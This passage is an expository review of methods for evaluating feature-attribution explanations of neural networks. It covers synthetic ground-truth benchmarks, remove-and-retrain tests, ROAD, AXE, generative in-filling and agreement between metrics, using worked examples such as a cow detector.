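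In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) drew six classes of shape (filled and empty circles, squares and triangles) over crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the class can't be inferred from the background. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on new images, and the researchers treated the shape's pixels as the correct attribution.

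They used this answer mainly to evaluate tests, by checking whether each test's scores rose and fell with an attribution's similarity to the shape. Their own composite score followed the similarity most closely. Average Drop, a common test that multiplies the image by the attribution and measures the loss of confidence, followed it least closely. On ordinary photographs, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well on Average Drop as real methods.

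Even in these images, the shape's pixels may not be the whole answer. To distinguish an empty circle from a filled one, a network must use the pixels inside it, which in an empty circle show only background. If the mask covers only the outline, the comparison counts attribution to those inner pixels as an error, although they are part of the evidence.

### Accurate networks that ignore half the evidence

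With all of these datasets, a network can solve the task in an unintended way. Many models can be equally accurate while using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *AttributionLab* demonstrates this with a dataset of only two images. One has a rectangle in the center and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other has a circle in the center and another near the lower right edge. A network trained on them reached 100% accuracy, and it remained that accurate when given only the objects near the edges. When given only the central objects, it did no better than guessing.

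This experiment used only two training images, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. The problem matters most for studies that rely on accuracy alone, such as the one by Domeniconi and colleagues. The removal checks in BAM and Kim and colleagues' comparisons between combinations would have revealed that the network ignored the central objects. But these checks work on whole objects, so they can't show whether a network recognizes a square by its area, its sides or one of its corners.

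### Networks with weights set by hand

*AttributionLab* removes this uncertainty by setting the weights as well as the data. In its main task, each image has four patches of different colors on a dark gray background, and the network names the color with the most pixels. The first layers detect exact color values. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the expression

G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

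is 1 if the whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. ReLU(G(x, N − 1) − G(x, N)) is therefore 1 only when x = N. For N = 5, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, identify a color, and later layers count its pixels.

In the known answer, each pixel of the winning color has a value of 1, each pixel of the other three colors has −1, and the background has 0. The score combines precision, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, with recall, the extent to which the attribution covers those pixels. A method passes if it scores at least 0.5.

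| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | baseline is the true background color | baseline is black |
| Occlusion | baseline is the true background color | baseline is black |
| LIME | a recent model divides the image into regions | an older algorithm divides it |
| DeepSHAP | the score ignores signs | the score counts signs |

The two baselines look almost identical to a person, since the background has a brightness of 20 out of 255. Nobody can look up the right baseline for a trained network, so the methods' dependence on it in the first two rows is a reason for caution.

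Setting the weights by hand determines what the network computes, but not how much importance each pixel should get. The network turns its pixel counts into probabilities with the softmax function, which exaggerates differences. If the winning color has 100 pixels and its only serious rival has 90, its probability is 99.995%. Removing one winning pixel lowers that to 99.988%, so if importance is measured by removing a single pixel, each one has almost none. The value of 1 is a sensible answer for the count, but other answers are also possible for the probability.

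### Perturbation tests against the known answer

Researchers can also use a network with a known answer to evaluate the tests themselves. *AttributionLab* ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the known answer and then by three perturbation tests, and computed the correlation between the rankings. One version of the color network simulates how unpredictably trained networks respond to unfamiliar inputs. In this version, any color other than the background and the four target colors activates extra channels with random connections to the counting layers. The perturbation tests trigger this "unseen data effect" because they paint removed pixels black.

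The last row of the table comes from a simpler network that counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder when that count is divided by 30. For this network, black does mean that a pixel is absent.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, with the unseen data effect | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Colors, described as without it | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
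| White pixels | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. Recomputing their correlations from the ranks printed in the paper's appendix gives different values: −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with the effect, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without it. The two rows also use different versions of the known answer, since one counts only positive contributions and the other counts all of them. According to the appendix, the second network is still susceptible to the effect. With only eight methods to rank, a few changes of position can change a correlation a lot.

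The comparison therefore can't show how much harm the unseen data effect does. But in both sets of figures, all three tests agree much less with the known answer on the first color network than on the white-pixel network. So a perturbation test can recover a known answer almost perfectly when its removal rule matches what counts as "absent" in the model, although *AttributionLab* also had to adapt the tests to suit the remainders.

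### Unit tests for attribution methods

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) builds many small networks instead of one larger one. Each isolates a single kind of behavior, much as a unit test checks one part of a program. In one network, a feature can cancel another. In another, the value 0 is itself evidence, as a heart rate of zero would be. This approach revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

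One of the networks contains features that add the same amount to the raw score of every class. Such a feature might change the scores for two classes from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4, which leaves the probabilities the same. Lee and colleagues count these features as irrelevant. They are null features for the probabilities, but someone explaining a raw score should give them credit.

The package also includes networks that compute logical formulas. It lists a correct attribution for plain AND and OR. For formulas in general it lists none and uses infidelity instead, even though the user can read the entire formula. The cow detector is a kind of OR, so even the answer listed for OR depends on a definition of importance.

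### What a failure on a simple case proves

*AttributionLab* acknowledges that its networks don't fully resemble trained ones. They have conventional layers, and one network has about 675,000 weights, but training did not produce those weights. Yang answered a similar question about pasted images by saying that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Kim and colleagues likewise expect their scores to be a rough upper limit on how well a method will do in practice. On this view, these tests are more useful for ruling out methods than for showing that a method works.

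This is a good reply if the simple case is easier for the method, not just easier for people to understand. The color detector responds fully to one exact shade and not at all to a shade one step away. Trained networks are unlikely to be so abrupt, and such jumps cause problems for methods that rely on gradients. A failure is most informative when its cause also occurs in ordinary networks, as a poor choice of baseline does. *AttributionLab* compares heatmaps for a network trained on ImageNet and finds that they also change with the baseline, but nobody knows which of those heatmaps is right.

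### Evaluation without an ideal answer

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject the search for ideal answers, at least for models that classify rows of a table. They propose three principles for any test of an attribution:

- Local contextualization: the test should not always favor the same attribution for different inputs.
- Model relativism: it should not always favor the same attribution for different models.
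- On-manifold evaluation: its result should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

They argue that comparison with an ideal answer violates the first two principles. For linear models, researchers often take the weights as the correct attribution for every input. If the test then compares only rankings and signs, the weights (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98) lead to identical scores, although the second feature hardly matters in one model and matters almost as much as the first in the other. Perturbation tests violate the third principle because they use artificial inputs.

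Their own test, AXE, treats an attribution as good if its top features predict what the model does. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar rows in the real dataset.
3. Predict the model's output from its outputs for those rows.

The score is the share of inputs for which the prediction is right, and computing it doesn't require running the model on artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output depends only on whether feature 1 is positive, and with data in four clusters around (±2, ±2). An attribution that ranks feature 1 first scores about 1, because neighbors with a similar feature 1 all have the same output. One that ranks feature 2 first scores about 0.5, because neighbors with a similar feature 2 have mixed outputs. A test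 that changes the top feature slightly can't distinguish the two attributions, because small changes never move the input across the boundary at zero.

Their main experiment concerns fairwashing, which means using a misleading explanation to make an unfair model look fair. They used a published attack that produces models whose decisions depend on a protected feature (race or gender). These models behave differently on artificial inputs, so that LIME or SHAP will report a harmless feature as the most important. A good test should score an attribution that names the protected feature above one that names the harmless one.

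| Test | What should happen | Failures in ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | the top feature predicts the output | 0 |
| Prediction gap, important features | disturbing the top feature changes the output a lot | 3 |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | disturbing the other features changes it little | 7 |

In the ten cases, the protected feature scored between 0.955 and 1 on AXE, and the decoys scored between 0.68 and 0.77. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the three principles to groups of models with similar predictions and again reports that AXE detects every case of fairwashing.

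### What AXE assumes

AXE needs no ideal answer, but it does define a feature as important if the feature predicts the model's output in the available data. A feature can do that without influencing the model. Suppose the cow detector uses only the pasture, with weights (0, 1, 0), and the data consist of 100 photographs.

| Photographs | Number | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on pasture | 45 | 1 |
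| Cow elsewhere | 5 | 0 |
| Pasture without a cow | 5 | 1 |
| Neither | 45 | 0 |

With n = 1 and enough neighbors to represent the data, the Shapley attribution (0, 1, 0) scores 100%. The fixed mask (1, 0, 0) scores 90%, because the presence of a cow predicts the output in 90 of the photographs. If cows appeared in exactly the photographs with pasture, the mask would also score 100%. An attribution that credited only the sky, a null feature, would score 100% too if sky was visible in exactly the photographs with pasture.

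The decoys in the fairwashing experiment weren't close substitutes for the protected feature. If one had been, as a postcode might be for race, AXE could have scored it almost as highly.

AXE takes nothing from the model except its outputs on the dataset. So if two models agree on every row, AXE must give any attribution the same score for both, even if one uses race and the other uses the postcode. The 2026 paper's version of model relativism requires a test to favor different attributions when models with similar predictions work differently, but the paper claims only that AXE can distinguish models whose predictions differ.

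Like Ju and colleagues, Rawal and colleagues object that a perturbation test has a matching attribution method, but AXE has one too. A program could try every set of n features and keep the one whose neighbors best predict the output. That set would be AXE's pseudo-ground truth.

One reason for this definition is that several user studies suggest explanations are useful when they help people predict what a model will do. For that purpose, a feature that only accompanies the real cause may be good enough. But an auditor who has to establish whether a bank's model uses race needs to know the cause itself, which requires examining the model or changing its inputs.

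## Whether test inputs must stay in distribution

Changing an input is the most direct way to find out what a model uses, but it can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls after part of an image is removed, that part may have contained evidence, or the model may respond erratically to images with holes in them. An ordinary deletion test can't distinguish between these explanations.

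Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and most of the original drop occurred because the first model had not been trained on such images.

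### The cow detector with realistic replacements

Suppose half of the photographs contain both the cow and the pasture, the other half contain neither, and the sky is independent of both. A deletion test that removes the pasture but keeps the cow then creates a combination that never occurs in the data. To avoid this, we can replace the removed features with values drawn from the data, given the features that remain. If we remove the cow and keep the pasture, this always puts the cow back. If we remove both, it puts both back half the time, so the average output is 0.5.

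| Ranking | Deletion area, zeros | Deletion area, filled from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Fixed mask | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Random order | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Lower scores are better, so both rules give the same order. But the gap between the Shapley attribution and the mask halves, from 0.17 to 0.08, because the average output now falls only to 0.5 instead of 0.

Realistic replacements weaken the deletion test more when the model uses only the pasture. With zeros, this model's Shapley attribution scored 0.17 on deletion and the mask scored 0.67. With realistic replacements, both scored 0.83. The model gives the same output as the cow detector for every photograph in these data, so only inputs that never occur there could show whether it uses the cow or the pasture.

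In-distribution test inputs may be enough for someone who will only apply the model to similar photographs. But if the data contains no photographs of cows on beaches, finding out what the model will do with such a photograph requires an input from outside the data.

### Removing pixels and retraining

The test that Hooker and colleagues proposed is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

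1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of each image's pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy is better because it means the attribution found the pixels that contain the information. The gaps are no longer out of distribution, since the new network trained on images with gaps.

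Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three large image collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than randomly chosen pixels, on every collection and at every percentage. SmoothGrad was no improvement. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

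Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the attributions explain. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the removed pixels may have been unimportant, or the remaining pixels may contain the same information.

For the pasture-only model, following a correct attribution means removing the pasture from every photograph, but the new network can learn to use the cow instead, so its accuracy stays at 100%. Accuracy also stays at 100% when an attribution wrongly credits the sky, so the test doesn't distinguish the two attributions. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing different amounts and looking for the point at which accuracy suddenly falls. This can reveal that a group of features is redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

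Their demonstration on artificial data has a related problem. Only four of its 16 features contain information about the label, and what they consider the worst possible ranking puts the other twelve first. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly lowers a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy holds until only the four informative features are left, which they take as proof that ROAR exposes the bad ranking.

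But all 16 features share a source of noise. A fitted linear model will generally give weight to the twelve uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model depends on those twelve, so the early fall without retraining is at least partly a correct result. After retraining, the new model can subtract the noise using the four features alone. ROAR therefore measured which features are informative in the data, while ordinary deletion measured which ones the original model used.

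### What the shape of a gap gives away

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed area. In an example from Rong and colleagues, a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, which the test then removes. The new network can still infer the answer from the position of the gap, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the attribution a bad score.

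They measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained only on the masks, which show where pixels were removed but not the image itself, reached almost 80% accuracy for one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The leak has an exact description in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image, then

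I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The accuracy of the retrained network reflects the left-hand side. The test is supposed to measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the mask. The third term can cancel the second, but only if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. When every removed pixel has the same color, the mask is easy to recover, so the third term is close to zero and almost all the information in the mask counts toward the left-hand side.

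Rong and colleagues therefore make the gaps hard to see. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, weighting the four that share a side with it by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Where neighboring pixels are also missing, this gives a set of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little random noise, which keeps a network from learning to detect the averages.

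The table shows how this changed the rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, all of them versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation.

| Rank correlation between | One fixed color | Neighbor averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
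| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues leave out retraining because it hardly changes the ranking once the gaps are hidden. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds for one attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. It also avoids the main objection to ROAR because it tests the original network.

### Why blurred heatmaps do well

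Both ROAR and ROAD tend to reward blurred heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attributions with a standard filter that used neither the image nor the network. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect: its own attribution method did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which produce smooth heatmaps, but smoothing its heatmaps closed the gap.

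Song and colleagues point out that blurring can't add information about the network to an attribution, but it can average out noise, so a blurred heatmap may be a better guide to the important area. Their comparison of two random controls is stronger evidence. They removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs and retrained the network, which reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depends on the network, but the rectangle gets a much better score because it hides details that neighboring pixels would otherwise reveal.

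They also prove that an attribution can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. Suppose an input has two random bits and the label equals the first. The original attribution ranks the first bit higher for some models and the second higher for others, and the test removes the higher-ranked bit. When it removes the second bit, the first still reveals the label. If every attribution is replaced with one that always ranks the first bit higher, the test always removes the label, which gives the best possible score. The new attribution is a fixed mask, the same for every model, and it scores better because it marks where the information is in the data.

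Song and colleagues would keep both tests, but they recommend reporting how rough or smooth each method's masks are alongside its score. In their experiments, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

### Negative attributions and keeping the top features

Cai and colleagues trace much of ROAR's results for the basic methods to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so pixels with large negative values, which are often part of the object, stay in the image.

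A feature can raise the raw score of a class and still get a negative attribution for its probability. Suppose a network has two classes, cow and ox, with raw scores of 0, so each has a probability of 0.5. A patch of brown hide adds 1 to the score for cow and 2 to the score for ox. The probability of cow falls to 0.27, so the patch gets an attribution of −0.23, although it is informative. In a task with more classes, ROAR would leave the patch in place, and the new network could use it to separate cows from birds and cars.

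Hooker and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. When they squared the attributions, which removes the signs, the three basic methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. The much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad need another explanation. These two methods may have benefited from the preference for smooth masks, because they tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over a wider area.

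Cai and colleagues propose to keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest, so that higher accuracy is better. Features with negative values then disappear early. They offer three versions:

- KEAR ("keep and retrain") trains a new network from scratch.
- KAFT ("keep and fine-tune") starts from the original network and adjusts it using part of the training data.
- KAFT-C adjusts only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores.

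KAFT-C uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, which makes it about 100 times faster than KEAR. It also stays closer to the network that the attributions explain, because it leaves the weights of all the earlier layers unchanged.

A companion test removes the features with the largest absolute values first and adjusts the final layer in the same way. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, and a larger area is better. Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise along the path from the baseline.

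| Network and dataset | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 | not tested |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | 30.07 |
| SwinT, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | 30.05 |

On three smaller datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients again scored worse than random on ROAR, while Integrated Gradients came first on all the new versions. Cai and colleagues count this in favor of their tests, because they expected that order from theory. This is fairly weak evidence, because Integrated Gradients and the tests use the same baseline for absent features, which may favor the method. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and retraining, and found that the scores of different methods were too close together to be much use.

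Contrary to expectations, Integrated Gradients was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking on SwinT, a vision transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the straight path, as they do for f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)². On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are always equal, so Integrated Gradients gives both of them 0, even though changing either one alone would change the output from 0 to 1. Noise moves the path off the diagonal, which may be why the smoothed version does so well.

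### Filling gaps with a generative model

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and makes the altered images realistic. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Their test, FUD, keeps the pixels with the highest attributions, replaces the rest with noise and uses the generator to complete the image.

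An ordinary generator might complete it too well. If the kept pixels show a cat's ear, the generator will probably draw the rest of the cat, and the classifier's confidence will then reflect the drawing. FUD therefore steers the generator away from the predicted class y. In simplified form, each step changes the image xₜ to

xₜ₋₁ = xₜ + c · [∇ log P(xₜ) − ∇ log P(y | xₜ)] + √(2c) · ε,

and then resets the kept pixels to their original values. Here c is the step size and ε is random noise. The first gradient comes from the generator and moves the image towards more probable images. The second comes from the classifier, and subtracting it discourages new evidence for y. Because the classifier's gradient is unreliable on near-noise, FUD leaves this term out at first. In an experiment on the timing, Zhu and colleagues used it only for the last 5% of the steps.

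The FUD score is higher if the classifier stays confident as fewer of the original pixels remain. Zhu and colleagues used an automatic detector of unusual images to check whether the test images stay in distribution. The table gives the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen test image as more unusual than an ordinary photograph, so 0.5 is ideal.

| Test | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
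|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Infidelity | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ROAD | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD's images come closest to ordinary photographs on both networks, but the detector still does better than chance at telling them apart. On ResNet-50, FUD's margin over ROAD's neighbor averages is small for a method that takes about four seconds to generate each image.

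The confidence curves also became smoother. With Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, a measure of how steadily confidence falls went from 0.22 to 0.69, where 1 means that confidence never rises. The rankings changed too. ISA had the best insertion score of 11 attribution methods but came tenth on FUD. These results do not establish that the FUD ranking is right, because there was no known answer to compare it with.

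Zhu and colleagues also report that FUD's images are much closer to the original photographs than those from the other tests. This is a doubtful advantage, because a generator that restored exactly what the test had removed would produce the closest images.

The steering also has a drawback, because it uses the classifier's own gradient to choose the new pixels. Small changes along such a gradient can greatly alter the output without being visible, so some of the fall in confidence may come from the filling. Zhu and colleagues cite such adversarial effects as a reason not to run the test with only the unimportant pixels kept.

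FUD's two aims, producing a realistic image and withholding the evidence, conflict in the cow detector's data. If we keep the pasture and remove the cow, every realistic completion contains a cow, which the steering term discourages.

Cai and colleagues object to generative filling in general because researchers lose precise control over what replaces the removed features. They also warn that the test may be biased if its replacement differs from the attribution's baseline.

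### Rewriting text until the prediction changes

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses a second language model to edit text. The test hides the 10% of words that the attribution ranks highest. The editor then fills the gaps to change the label, for example from a positive film review to a negative one. If the prediction doesn't change, the test hides another 10%, up to half of the text. An attribution scores better when fewer words have to be hidden before the prediction changes.

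FUD is designed to keep evidence for the original class out of the filling, while the editor is designed to add evidence for a rival class. Both are meant to keep the altered input natural.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of the language model Gemma, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one trained to follow general instructions. They counted a text as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original texts. The table gives the percentages for film reviews, as ranges over three attribution methods and, in the first row, three editors.

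| Replacement for the top words | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's words | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Nothing (words deleted) | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| A marker for unknown words | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

The editor makes a large difference for the instruction-following model. The low numbers for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret, because the detector relies on a model's sensitivity to unnatural text, which fine-tuning can reduce. However, the rankings of attribution methods for the fine-tuned model were similar under all the replacements, which suggests that the choice of replacement matters less for that model. For the instruction-following model, the rankings agreed well only among the three editors.

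When the test used one of the editors and hid words in order of gradient size, it had to hide an average of 33.5% of the words in a film review to change the fine-tuned model's prediction. It had to hide 44.6% in a random order and 45.7% in the order given by Integrated Gradients. For the instruction-following model, no method consistently beat a random order on news articles.

The result depends on how well the editor works as well as on the attribution. An editor may change the prediction through a shortcut, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. It can also insert a strong word such as "dreadful" where the original word hardly mattered. The test then measures where evidence can be added, which may not be where the model found evidence in the original text.

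Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) developed a similar test for images in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*. They train a generator for each pair of classes to turn an image of one class into a matching image of the other, and usually keep the result only if the classifier gives the new class a score of at least 0.8. They then copy the highest-ranked pixels from the original into the generated image and measure how far the prediction moves back toward the original class. If the attribution is good, copying a few pixels is enough to move it back.

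The hybrid may look unnatural even if both images look natural. The counterpart of a cow on pasture would have neither cow nor pasture, so copying only the cow into it produces a cow without pasture, which never occurs in the data. This test can therefore distinguish the pasture-only model from the cow detector, which realistic filling cannot do.

### The case for testing on any input

Khakzar and colleagues reject the requirement that test inputs look natural. A model is a function that gives an output for any input, and by their definition an attribution method should identify what contributed to that output. On this view, it is an error for a method to assign importance to one of their null patches, even though no photograph looks like a patch on random noise.

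This is a good defense of their own test, because the attribution and the measured effects concern the same noise image. It supports deletion less well, because a deletion test computes the attribution for an ordinary photograph and then judges it by the model's response to other images with holes in them. The model's output for those images is real, but it may depend on the edges of the holes, which played no part in the original prediction.

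Deletion can also be defended when the attribution depends on the model's output for unnatural inputs. For example, the cow detector's Shapley values already depend on its output for a cow without pasture. If they are computed by setting features to zero, a deletion test that does the same uses the same inputs, and it can show that the attribution is wrong about them without using realistic images.

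An error on noise also doesn't show how often a method makes the same error on photographs, because a trained network may behave more regularly on images like those it trained on. Khakzar and colleagues' results are therefore a sound reason to doubt that a method works for every input, but weaker evidence of its error rate in a hospital or a factory.

### What each test changes

Tests that keep the input natural often change the model or rely on something else instead. The table compares the four families and the main variants.

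| Family | Test | Input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Deletion, insertion, infidelity | parts removed or altered | unchanged |
| Perturbation | ROAR, KEAR | parts removed | retrained from scratch |
| Perturbation | KAFT-C | parts removed | final layer adjusted |
| Perturbation | ROAD, FUD, text editors | parts replaced with likely content | unchanged |
| Localization | Boxes on photographs | unchanged | unchanged |
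| Localization | Grids and mosaics | several photographs combined | unchanged |
| Localization | DiFull | several photographs, processed separately | connections changed |
| Randomization | Random weights | unchanged | learned weights replaced |
| Randomization | Random labels | unchanged | retrained on wrong labels |
| Randomization | Random logit | unchanged | unchanged, but a different output |
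| Axiomatic | Proofs | none needed | any that meets the assumptions |
| Axiomatic | Generated null patches | patches on random noise | unchanged |

Only two of these tests run an ordinary model on ordinary inputs. The test that uses boxes on photographs relies on people to know where the evidence is, and the random logit test checks only whether the attribution changes with the class. Neither measures how much a feature contributed. To measure that for a trained network, a researcher has to compare the input with one in which the feature is different, and no natural input of that kind exists when features always occur together.

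## What a score tells and whether scores agree

Papers usually report a test's result as one number per attribution method and rank the methods by it. The ranking is easy to read, but it can hide how each method did on individual inputs, and a different test may reverse it.

### From one input to a ranking

Suppose we run the cow detector on 100 photographs. Ninety show a cow without pasture, ten show pasture without a cow, and all of them show the sky. The Shapley attribution gives all the credit to the cow in the first group and to the pasture in the second, while the fixed mask always gives it to the cow. The table shows the deletion area for each attribution (lower is better).

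| Photographs | Shapley | Fixed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Cow without pasture (90) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Pasture without a cow (10) | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The Shapley attribution ranks first, as it should, but the averages are close even though the mask is exactly right for ninety photographs and completely wrong for the other ten. If the mask were right for ten and wrong for ninety, its average would rise to 0.62. An average therefore describes how a method performs on one particular collection of inputs.

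It also doesn't show how often one method beats another. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, which needs much less computation, on 256 images from each of several datasets. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images according to most tests. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most of the images according to almost all tests.

The families differ in how far they support each step from a single input to a ranking.

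| Family | Result for one input | What it supports about a method |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | a number, such as a deletion area | an average and a ranking, for one removal rule |
| Localization | a hit or miss, or a share of the attribution | a hit rate or an average, and a ranking, for one set of marked regions |
| Randomization | the similarity of two attributions | a fail if the similarity stays high without good reason, but no ranking of the methods that pass |
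| Axiomatic | for some axioms, the size of a violation | a verdict on every input that meets the assumptions of a proof |

### Turning scores into verdicts and verdicts into scores

A researcher can turn a score into a pass or fail by choosing a cut-off. For the randomization test, Gevaert and colleagues count a method as failing if the rank correlation between its attributions for the trained and random models is above 0.2 in absolute value. Guided Backpropagation failed on all eight of their datasets, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients passed.

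Two other methods, XRAI and ScoreCAM, failed on many of the datasets, although their creators had reported that they passed. XRAI, which scores whole segments of an image, passed on MNIST in the new study too, but its creators had run the test only on that dataset. The creators of ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, had only compared the heatmaps by eye. A pass therefore applies only to a method on a particular model and dataset, and even then it depends on the cut-off.

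Averaging before applying a cut-off can hide failures. When Møller and colleagues randomized three networks, the rank correlations for Grad-CAM++ were 0.24, 0.00 and −0.49. Grad-CAM++ would fail on two of the three networks under the 0.2 rule, but the average in their summary is −0.08 because the positive and negative values cancel.

The monotonicity test starts from an empty input, adds the features from least to most important, and passes an attribution only if the output never falls. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied this test and 16 others to 13 attribution methods, on models that process documents such as forms and receipts. Most attributions failed the monotonicity test, because a little noise in the output is enough to break the rule, and the test could hardly distinguish any of the methods statistically. The test can also be too easy. Adding a feature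 never lowers the cow detector's output, so every attribution passes, including one that gives all the credit to the sky.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues met the same problem and replaced the pass/fail result with the share of steps that obey the rule. If one curve of 100 steps falls slightly at a single step and another falls at 50, both fail the original test, but they now score 0.99 and 0.50.

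The new score can rank methods, but it doesn't reflect the size of each fall, so a curve that falls once by 0.9 scores the same as one that falls once by 0.001. A pass meant that no feature lowered the output when added in that order, but a method can now score 0.99 even if one feature removes nearly all the evidence.

### How far tests agree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett and colleagues examined whether tests of attribution methods are reliable. According to Gevaert and colleagues, Tomsett's team found that scores depended heavily on how a test masked pixels and in what order. Tests that were all supposed to measure accuracy seemed to measure different properties.

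Gevaert and colleagues extended this work to 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets. They measured whether a test ranks the methods consistently from image to image with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Most tests had fairly low values.

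A low alpha may mean that the test is noisy, or that different methods really are better on different images. For Sensitivity-n, noise was a large part of the reason alpha was low. Removing random groups of image segments instead of random pixels gave a much clearer signal on large photographs.

Correlations between different tests were mostly low. Versions of the same test that used different replacement pixels agreed better, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.92 on ImageNet, and Gevaert and colleagues concluded that such versions are largely redundant. This is compatible with the evidence that the replacement can reorder the methods in a deletion test, because they computed each correlation across images for one method, then averaged over the methods. Tests can agree perfectly in that sense and still rank the methods in opposite orders, as in this invented example, where higher scores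 are better.

| Test and method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, method A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Test 1, method B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Test 2, method A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Test 2, method B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

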